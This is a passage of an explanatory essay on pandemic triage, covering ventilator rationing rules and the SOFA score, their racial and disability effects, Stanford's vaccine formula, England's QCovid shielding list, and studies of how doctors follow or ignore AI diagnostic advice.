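These figures look less impressive given that a program that sent every patient to an ordinary ward would have been right 69% of the time, since 2,454 of them went there. The researchers instead used random guessing as their benchmark and reported its accuracy as 4%. But a random choice among three destinations should be right about a third of the time, and 4% is roughly the accuracy of sending everyone home.

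The test also put the human-made tree at a disadvantage. The tree was good at recognising people who could go home, but only 124 of the patients had done so. If a patient went to a ward on arrival and to intensive care a week later, the tree's recommendation of a ward counted as a mistake, though it may have been right at the time. No doctors took part, even in what the paper calls the human-AI approach, because the researchers ran every method on old records. The study shows that machine learning was better than this tree at predicting where patients would end up, but not that software sorts patients better than a doctor who uses the tree as a guide.

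The researchers also tried adding palliative care as a fourth destination, and labelled every patient who had died as belonging there. The share of intensive care patients the programs identified fell to between 7% and 31%, and they identified at most 53% of those who died. The researchers advised leaving this option out, at least while beds are available. Including it would have turned a tool for sorting patients by urgency into one for rationing, because staff who followed it would have withheld intensive care from people who resembled earlier patients who had died.

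### What a rationing rule has to settle

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who will die without it. A model has correctly estimated each patient's chance of surviving with it.

| Patient | Chance of survival on the ventilator | Years left if the patient survives | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 72 | 70% | 12 | 8.4 |
| Ben, 58, with heart disease | 60% | 15 | 9 |
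| Carla, 40 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

A rule that aims to save the most lives puts Anna first, then Ben, then Carla. A rule that aims to save the most years of life reverses the order. A lottery gives each of them a one-in-three chance. A rule that favours the worst off could put Carla first, because she would die youngest, or Ben, if his heart disease results from a life in poverty. Improving the model can't help the hospital choose among these rules, since its predictions are already perfect.

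The length of treatment also matters. If Anna needs the ventilator for 20 days and other patients need it for only five, the hospital could treat four of them one after another. If each of the four has a 50% chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors is two, compared with 0.7 if Anna gets the ventilator. The bioethics paper *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* proposes an "ethical algorithm" that starts with the patients who have the best chance of surviving and need the shortest treatment. It uses criteria such as life expectancy only if there are too few ventilators for everyone with at least a moderate chance.

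Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, set out the arguments for simpler rules. Supporters of a lottery say that it treats every life as equal and that everyone can see how it works. Treating patients in order of arrival is easier still, but it ignores the chance of survival and penalizes people who reach hospital late because they lack transport, information or trust in doctors. Published plans disagree about whether key workers should get priority. According to one, a health worker ill enough to need a ventilator may not return to work in time to help anyone, and giving such workers priority can lead to judging people by their social worth. Another would extend priority to everyone in an essential job with a high risk of infection.

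### How crisis plans used the SOFA score

Most American plans for such a shortage, known as crisis standards of care, relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. The score rates six organ systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting) from 0 to 4, using the worst results from the past 24 hours. The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 24, with higher totals meaning more organ failure. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used SOFA. Its inventors designed it "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications" in patients with sepsis.

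Three widely copied plans set different cut-offs for top priority. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), the Pennsylvania plan gave top priority to patients with a score below 6, the New York plan to those below 8 and the Maryland plan to those below 9. A patient with a score of 7 would be in the top group in New York and Maryland but in the second group in Pennsylvania.

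Massachusetts added points for short life expectancy. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, describe the version that Boston hospitals prepared to use, which gave priority to patients with the fewest points. A SOFA score below 6 added 1 point, 6 to 9 added 2, 10 to 12 added 3, and anything higher added 4. A patient likely to die of another condition within five years got 2 more points, and one likely to die within a year got 4 more.

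The points contain an ethical judgement that is easy to miss. A woman with a SOFA score of 5 and a cancer that will probably kill her within a year gets 5 points. An otherwise healthy man with a SOFA score of 14 gets 4, so he goes ahead of her if the hospital must choose between them. Yet in the intensive care records that Miller and colleagues studied, about half of patients with scores of 12 or more died in hospital, compared with about 4% of those below 6. There may be good reasons to prefer a lower chance of many more years to a higher chance of a year or less, but that preference came from the people who wrote the plan, not from the SOFA score.

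The SOFA score also predicted death from COVID-19 poorly. Sherak and colleagues compared it with age alone among 2,648 COVID-19 patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system in spring and summer 2020. Age was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.795 against 0.679 for SOFA. Among the patients in intensive care, the figures were 0.698 and 0.562. SOFA did better than age among 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic, with 0.735 against 0.628. Many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died.

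Other studies have mostly had similar results. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* cites a study of 15,112 patients at 86 American centres in which SOFA, measured before patients went on a ventilator, also did worse than age. It mentions one possible explanation, that severe COVID-19 mainly affects the lungs, while SOFA counts failures across six organs. By contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 at Henry Ford Hospital, but that study had only 320 patients, all already in severe respiratory distress. The score may work better later in the illness, but a hospital short of ventilators needs a prediction on the day a patient requires one.

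If age predicts survival better than SOFA, a plan meant to save the most lives would rank patients partly by age. Many people would call that discrimination, so planners may prefer a less accurate score. They would then be accepting some extra deaths for the sake of another value, and they could defend that choice openly.

### Race and disability

A score can put Black patients lower on the list by overstating their risk of death. Even an accurate score can rank them lower if they arrive sicker, often because their earlier health and care were worse. Correcting the score would solve only the first problem.

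Miller and colleagues examined whether SOFA scores overstate Black patients' risk, using 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score of 4, but among those scoring below 6, the Pennsylvania plan's top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients died compared with 3.8% of White patients. Creatinine, the blood measure SOFA uses for kidney function, may be part of the reason. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well, so SOFA can rate them as sicker than they are.

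The researchers then raised the cut-off for Black patients until Black and White patients in the top group had equal death rates. This took two points and would have moved 2,601 stays into that group, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. They counted these patients as wrongly given lower priority in a severe shortage, which probably overstates the problem. Their tables imply that 9.4% of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7 died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores. So the score exaggerated Black patients' risk, but the Black patients with those scores were still more than twice as likely to die as the White patients in the top group. A plan that aimed only to save the most lives would have placed many of them behind that group anyway.

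Sherak and colleagues found that SOFA predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White COVID-19 patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which used the same Yale hospitals, found that Black patients had greater odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more. Rationing ventilators by SOFA would therefore have given a larger share of Black patients lower priority, even though the score was about equally accurate for both groups.

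Riviello and colleagues studied 498 intensive care patients whom six Boston hospitals scored in April and May 2020 in case ventilators ran out. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) fell in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The score was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. The difference mostly reflected who had COVID-19 (72% of Black patients and 32% of White patients), and the researchers found no racial gap in priority among patients with the disease or among those without it. The evidence is also thin, because the difference would not have been statistically significant with one fewer Black patient in the lowest group.

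Disability groups and other advocates objected to the original Massachusetts guidelines, published on 7 April 2020, because they gave extra points for existing illnesses. These illnesses are more common among disabled people and some ethnic minorities. After protests, the state replaced this criterion on 20 April with a doctor's estimate of life expectancy.

After the change in Massachusetts, patients with a stable disability no longer lost priority because of their diagnosis, but those whose condition shortened their life still did. The plan now depended on doctors' guesses about how long disabled people would live. SOFA assesses brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates speech among other responses, so a person who has never been able to speak can score as if the illness had damaged their brain.

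Some proposed remedies change the rule instead of the score. Miller and colleagues describe reserve systems, in which a hospital sets aside a share of ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and applies the triage score only within each share. This would help groups who are sicker on arrival and would rank lower even with a perfectly accurate score, but someone would have to choose the size of the share.

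### Trying the rules on real patients

Researchers can't run a trial of rationing, so they simulate it using patient records. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used records from 3,707 admissions of patients who went on a ventilator in a Rochester, New York, hospital system between April 2020 and May 2021. About a third of the patients had COVID-19. Under each of six rules, the simulation gave ventilators to half of all the patients and assumed that the rest died. The table shows how many more lives per 1,000 patients each rule saved than a lottery did.

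| Rule | Lives saved per 1,000 compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29 |
| Colorado (SOFA, existing illness and age) | 26 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 17 |
| New York (SOFA in bands) | 13 |
| Maryland (SOFA in bands and existing illness) | 9 |

The age rule also saved the most years of life, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients, compared with about 420 for the New York and Maryland rules. Saving lives and saving years can conflict, as Anna and Carla show, but in Rochester the two aims mostly favoured the same people, because younger patients were more likely to survive and had longer to live. The choice between them may therefore matter less than it seems, but a hospital can find out only by checking how often the aims conflict among its own patients.

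The shortage of ventilators affected survival far more than the rule for allocating them. About 726 of every 1,000 patients survived when there were enough ventilators, compared with about 363 when there were half as many and they were allocated by lottery. The best rule saved 29 of the 363 lives lost to the shortage, or about 8%.

In Rochester, Black patients were younger than White patients (56 versus 64 on average) and had slightly lower SOFA scores. Under the age rule, 60% of Black patients and 47% of White patients got a ventilator, while under the New York rule about half of each group did. A plan that disadvantages Black patients in one city may therefore favour them in another. The rules that saved the most lives overall also produced the largest differences between racial groups in lives saved.

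The Boston team ran a similar comparison on its 244 ventilated patients. If 140 had gone without a ventilator, the score would have led to 76 extra deaths and a lottery to about 88. If only 30 had gone without, the score would have led to 8 extra deaths and a lottery to 23. A lottery did not consistently reduce deaths in any racial group. These results are a fair argument for using a score despite its faults, at least for people who care mainly about the number of survivors.

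Following a triage score can lead to more deaths, even when the score is meant to prevent them. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied the state's guideline, which was written to save the most lives, to one health system's patients during the city's spring 2020 surge. Rationing would have lasted 15 days and affected about 164 people, nearly a quarter of those who needed a ventilator in that period. The guideline allowed staff to move a ventilator from one patient to another. The patients who would have lost theirs had a 44.4% chance of survival, compared with 34.8% for the newly intubated patients who would have received them, so the guideline might have increased deaths in this surge.

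### Whether AI rationed any ventilators

There seems to be no documented case of a hospital letting AI decide who got a ventilator. Doctors in the worst-hit places did ration at the bedside, according to early reports cited in *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*. But the Boston hospitals found enough beds and ventilators and never used their scores. Bartenschlager and colleagues wrote that shortages had not so far forced German doctors to make such choices.

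A 2020 paper, *How artificial intelligence and machine learning can help healthcare systems respond*, argued that AI risk scores could help allocate scarce resources efficiently and so save lives. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* lists the benefits that supporters expect from AI triage, such as learning from new patients as a disease unfolds and adjusting thresholds quickly as supplies change. *What Can COVID-19 Teach Us about Using AI in Pandemics?* (Laudanski, Shea and colleagues, 2020) also favoured using AI for triage, but called it a very controversial use for which neither doctors nor the public were prepared, and noted that hospitals had tried few of the published models in practice.

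Rochester came closest to automation. Staff there built a data feed that pulled clinical information on every inpatient from the records software every 30 minutes, ready for use in triage. The software would have calculated the SOFA scores, but a committee had written New York's rule for turning them into priorities.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Vaccines were also scarce in December 2020, and Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that the list included only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were treating and intubating COVID-19 patients. Some senior doctors who had worked from home since March were on the list. The residents protested on 18 December, and a manager told them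 that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked.

Stanford Medicine's vaccine algorithm was a formula whose factors and weights were chosen by people, with no machine learning. It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* lists what earned points: an age of 65 or over or 25 or under, state health guidelines, and figures for COVID-19 infections and tests in the employee's job and department. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they got no points for age. ProPublica also found that residents were at a disadvantage because they rotate between units and had no assigned location.

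A hospital department head told staff that the formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none would be in the first 5,000. This mistake is easy to make with a ranked list because, if a whole group lacks the same points, its members rank close together and a cut-off just above them excludes nearly all of them.

It was also unclear what the formula was meant to achieve. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, suggest that it was designed to prevent deaths more than infections, which would make it more reasonable than it looked. If the virus killed 1 in 100 infected people aged 68 and 1 in 5,000 aged 30, a 30-year-old resident would need 50 times a 68-year-old doctor's chance of infection to face the same risk of death. But if the only aim had been to protect people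 whose age put them at high risk of death, the doses should have gone to 85-year-olds outside the hospital. Health workers went first because they were exposed to the virus and other people needed them at work, and ranking them mainly by age ignored those reasons.

Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have caught the error without advanced methods. If it had asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, he said, it would soon have seen that almost no residents made the list. The chief residents wrote that leaders had known about the error three days before the vaccinations began. Stanford's chief medical officer declined to comment on that claim, but said that people had mistaken drafts for review for final lists.

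The hospital dropped the formula. On the evening of the protest it gave out doses first come, first served until they ran out, and afterwards it asked department heads who was at greatest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. At UCSF, a nearby hospital, a group of doctors, administrators and ethicists had put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group. One surgical fellow there said a lottery had given her an early appointment. So UCSF also followed explicit rules, but they were simple enough for staff to check against what they saw around them.

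### QCovid and the English shielding list

England's shielding list was the largest list of the pandemic based on a statistical model. The government advised people at high risk to shield, which meant staying at home and avoiding contact with others. In February 2021 it applied QCovid, the general population model described earlier, to patients' records and added about 1.7 million people to the list.

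Any number of people can stay at home, so adding someone to the shielding list took nothing from anyone else. But the list also moved many people up the queue for vaccines, which were scarce. For most of them, earlier vaccination was probably the greater benefit, because England was already in lockdown and the government ended its shielding advice on 1 April.

A government that uses a risk model this way still has to decide whether "high risk" means a high chance of dying or a high chance compared with people of the same age. The model can estimate both but can't determine which to use. Suppose a healthy 68-year-old has a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying from COVID-19, which is typical at that age, and a 35-year-old with a serious illness has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 20 times that of a healthy 35-year-old. A cut-off based on the first measure favours the 68-year-old, and one based on the second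 favours the 35-year-old.

Errors in medical records led to errors in the list. Some women received letters because their records counted diabetes during a past pregnancy as a current illness. When a record lacked a patient's weight or ethnic group, the software had to assume a value, and a cautious assumption puts more healthy people on the list. A mistaken letter can frighten someone and keep her at home for weeks, but she has time to ask her doctor to check it, unlike a patient on a ventilator list. The tests of QCovid's accuracy measured how well it predicted deaths, not whether the extra letters prevented any.

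### The case for written rules, and the case against

Under written rules, patients with the same condition should get the same decision whichever hospital they are in and however tired their doctor is. Rules also speed up decisions, especially when software collects the data, and take some of the burden off staff. Under American plans, a separate triage team makes rationing decisions so that the doctors treating a patient don't have to refuse her a ventilator. Laudanski and colleagues argue that even slight help with these decisions might reduce cases of post-traumatic stress among doctors.

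The best argument for such rules is that outsiders can examine them before they harm anyone. Advocates in Massachusetts read the state's plan and got it changed within two weeks. Because New York had published its guideline, researchers could show that it might take ventilators from the wrong patients. If Stanford's managers had chosen 5,000 people by private judgement, the residents might still have lost out, and it would have been harder to prove. This advantage disappears when a rule is secret or too complicated to follow, and Stanford's staff did not see their rule until after it had done damage.

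Critics reply that a score makes a moral choice look like a measurement, since adding 4 points for a short life expectancy appears as technical as adding 4 for failing organs. Hospitals also usually count a missing test result as normal, so a patient who has had fewer blood tests can look healthier than she is and move up the list. And the score describes a patient at only one moment. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that SOFA can change enough within hours to reverse a triage decision.

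The hardest objection to a scoring rule is that it can misjudge unusual patients. A man may have a high score because of a long-standing kidney condition that has nothing to do with his chance of surviving pneumonia. A doctor would see this at once, but a rule applied without exceptions would lower his priority. Yet allowing exceptions also allows the favouritism and prejudice that the rule was supposed to prevent. Massachusetts faced this choice when it replaced a checklist of illnesses with doctors' judgements of life expectancy. In Boston, neither version on its own produced a statistically significant difference between Black and White patients, but both groups of patients were too small to show which version was fairer.

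## How people use the advice they are given

A triage plan that allows exceptions depends on doctors noticing when a score is wrong for a patient. Hospitals relied on the same safeguard for most of their AI tools, which gave advice that a person could overrule. This safeguard improves decisions only if people overrule the advice mainly when it is wrong.

### Following too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. People also make the opposite mistake and reject or discount good advice. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

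In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest scans, an AI correctly judges whether the patient has COVID-19 on 900, and a radiologist working alone does so on 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 720 scans and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the AI is right 180 times and the radiologist 80 times.

A reviewer can't catch the 20 errors she shares with the AI, because the AI gives the same wrong answer she does. Her review can therefore correct at most 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes, and it gives her 180 chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

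| What she does when they disagree | AI errors caught | Correct AI answers overruled | Scans right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Follows it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong | 8 | 18 | 890 |
| Follows it 90% of the time when it is right, 50% when it is wrong | 40 | 18 | 922 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 80 | 180 | 800 |

In the second row, a person checks every scan and the result is worse than with no check. Her ability to tell good advice from bad matters more than how often she follows it. If she overrules 10% of the correct answers, for example, she has to catch more than 18 of the 80 errors, or about 23%, before her review improves the result.

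The example also makes review look more effective than it is, because it assumes that clinicians and the AI make unrelated mistakes. A faint or blurred scan is hard for both. In the chest X-ray experiment reported in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were right about 25% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, whether or not they saw its answer. The paper takes this as a sign that clinicians do not rely heavily on wrong advice. But the 25% score without advice also means that most clinicians would have misread these X-rays anyway, so they had few correct answers to lose by following the AI and could catch few of its errors.

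### Reading COVID-19 scans with AI

*AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early test of radiologists reading scans with AI help. Six radiologists with 10 to 20 years of experience sorted 119 CT scans into COVID-19 and other pneumonia, then did so again at least a day later, with the scans in a new order and the model's prediction provided. Their average accuracy rose from 85% to 90% (about 101 to 107 scans), sensitivity from 79% to 88% and specificity from 88% to 91%. The model alone got 114 scans right, though it may have learned to tell Chinese scans from American ones.

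The radiologists always read the scans without the model first and with it second, so some of the gain could come from having seen the scans before, although nobody had told them how they did the first time. The model's accuracy also fell from 96% to 87% on scans from other hospitals. The radiologists never read those scans with its help, so the study didn't measure how worse advice would have affected them.

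In *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study* (Miyazaki, Ikejima and colleagues, 2023), eight Japanese radiologists sorted 180 X-rays into normal lungs, bacterial pneumonia and COVID-19, with and without a model's probabilities. The X-rays came from a hospital that had supplied none of the model's training data, and the order of the two readings was randomized so that it would not bias the comparison. With the model's probabilities, five radiologists became more accurate, two stayed the same and one got slightly worse.

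In South Korea, *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial program trained on ordinary lung problems but not on COVID-19. Five chest radiologists and five doctors from other specialties read X-rays from 172 patients, then saw the program's result and could change their answers. The table gives accuracy for the first two studies and, for the Korean one, the AUROC for detecting CT-confirmed pneumonia.

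| Study | Readers | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 6 radiologists | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Miyazaki and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 69.6% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 chest radiologists | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.790 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 other doctors | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.790 |

Readers did better with AI in every row, though the difference was negligible for the Korean chest radiologists. They did not do better than the AI alone in any row.

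One of the Korean cases shows how good advice can help. A patient had a fever, breathlessness and a negative PCR test, and eight of the ten doctors thought the X-ray showed pneumonia. After they saw that the program had marked nothing on it, only three still thought so. A CT scan had shown clear lungs and a clot in a lung artery, which needs quite different treatment from pneumonia.

Few researchers tested people reading images with AI assistance. Kriza, Amenta and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, searched for papers published up to January 2021 that compared AI with human readers. Of the 12 they tabulated, nine only compared the software with people. The other three tested the same readers with and without the software. One was Bai and colleagues' study of six radiologists, and the other two had three readers each.

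### When the advice is wrong

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice about COVID-19 scans, so the evidence has to come from studies of other diseases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest older experiment. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

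Those drops are large, but the suggestions were invented, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases. The harm from automation bias depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as how readily people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined tissue with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 32 observations, the pathologist's accuracy fell after seeing the AI's answer, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

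Radiologists can be good at spotting an AI tool's mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 (88%), though this count leaves out any AI errors that most of them accepted.

A COVID-19 model that works well in the first wave earns its users' trust, as the ten correct suggestions did at the start of the mammogram experiment, and may then get worse as the patients change. Nobody has measured whether staff who had come to rely on a COVID-19 tool noticed when it started to fail.

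### Why an accurate tool may not help

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly tested older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations often fell short on making decisions, and did best on creating content and on tasks at which people outperformed the AI. One likely reason for the last result is that someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at noticing its mistakes.

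Expecting doctors who use a program to outperform both the program alone and unassisted doctors is a demanding standard. The Korean doctors from other specialties did much better with the program than without it, but worse than the program did alone. A hospital that would never let software read X-rays unsupervised should compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones.

Accurate AI advice does not always improve people's decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, which dated from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Clinical history,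 which the AI did not have, did improve performance.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors in how they combined the AI's evidence with their own. A simplified version of their model is

log odds after advice = log odds from her own reading + b × evidence in the AI's prediction

If the AI's evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, b, the weight the radiologist gives that evidence, should be 1. A value above 1 is automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues found a value below 1, which they call automation neglect. Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

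Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50% (odds of 1). The AI's prediction, taken as new evidence, would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the chance to 80%. She gives it half weight, so she multiplies the odds by only 2, the square root of 4, and her estimate rises to 67%. If the AI detected something she missed, she should have gone to 80%. If it was reacting to the same hazy patch, it gave her no new evidence and she should have stayed at 50%, so she moved too far even though she discounted the advice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the advice too little weight can never by itself make a reader worse, but counting shared evidence twice can.

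Accuracy was measured by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most lung conditions have no definitive test. An AI that correctly detected something all five had missed would have been marked wrong.

Radiologists followed advice too much in the mammogram experiment and too little in the X-ray experiment. These results need not conflict, because the same group can make both mistakes. An experiment that counts only the cases with wrong advice will detect only automation bias.

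### Doctors using language models

Because language models can be asked about almost any patient, the question of how people use AI advice now extends beyond scans. In the first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to doctors with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

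*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two later trials with more favourable results for doctors assisted by AI. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

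*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points.

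The training did not protect these doctors. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

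The paper's counts can be broken down in the same way as the example of the 1,000 scans. CORA's answer was right for 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. In 48 cases CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, and doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. In 171 cases CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, but doctors switched in only 110 and rejected the correct answer in the other 61. CORA improved the doctors' decisions a lot, and copying its answer every time would have improved them more, even though they would have got wrong the 31 decisions where they had rightly kept their own answer.

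All of these experiments used written cases or questions. The best evidence from real clinics comes from a trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomised 103 clinical officers to use patient records software with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The model checked their notes as they typed and showed a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful.

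Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and staff, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts who reviewed samples of the notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

A panel examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response to the advice was justified in only 284 cases. It may have been too harsh, since it worked from records, while the officers saw the patients. Even so, ignoring good advice looks like a much larger problem in these clinics than following bad advice.

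### Redeployed staff, a new disease and fatigue

In spring 2020, hospitals moved doctors from other specialties onto COVID-19 wards. The Korean results suggest that these doctors had the most to gain from software, since non-radiologists improved and chest radiologists did not. They may also have been the most likely to accept its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check.

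It can be sensible for a beginner to defer more to AI advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists used a language model to help interpret brain MRI reports. Juniors changed 30% of their diagnoses and seniors 21%, and about 81% of all the changes were correct. A redeployed doctor with a reliable tool should probably follow it often, but most of the scan-reading tools available in 2020 had not been shown to be reliable enough for that.

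Unfamiliarity with the disease seems to have had a similar effect on specialists. The eight Japanese radiologists had read bacterial pneumonia throughout their careers, and the AI did not significantly improve their ability to recognise it or normal lungs. It did help them recognise COVID-19, raising their AUROC from 0.716 to 0.762. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that this was because the radiologists had seen fewer COVID-19 cases. This inexperience would also make it harder for them to notice when the AI was relying on something irrelevant to the disease.

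There is almost no evidence on how fatigue affects the use of AI advice, and nobody seems to have compared how rested and exhausted staff used it during the pandemic. The Japanese radiologists had no time limit, and the Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes for six cases.

A plausible guess is that tired people do whatever takes less effort. Accepting a diagnosis already on the screen takes less effort than checking it, so fatigue would increase automation bias. Dismissing an alert takes less effort than acting on it, so fatigue would lead people to dismiss more alerts, as may have happened when Michigan's nurses faced many sepsis warnings. The Kenyan clinics, where the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, are consistent with this guess but do not test it.

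### Remedies

The best direct evidence is for showing people how uncertain the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pakistani design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

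The trial tested the signals together, so nobody knows which one helped. The case ratings may also have been tested on easy errors, which a researcher had planted and the three models could spot. The ratings might be less useful against mistakes that all language models tend to make. Giving people a number also does not guarantee that they will use it sensibly. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists probabilities, and the radiologists still did worse when the AI was unsure.

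Explanations have a poorer record. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not correct this. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of doctors reading X-rays with advice that either pointed to a specific area or gave a more general explanation. DOTmed, a trade news site, reports that when the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with the area marked and 85.3% with the general explanation. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

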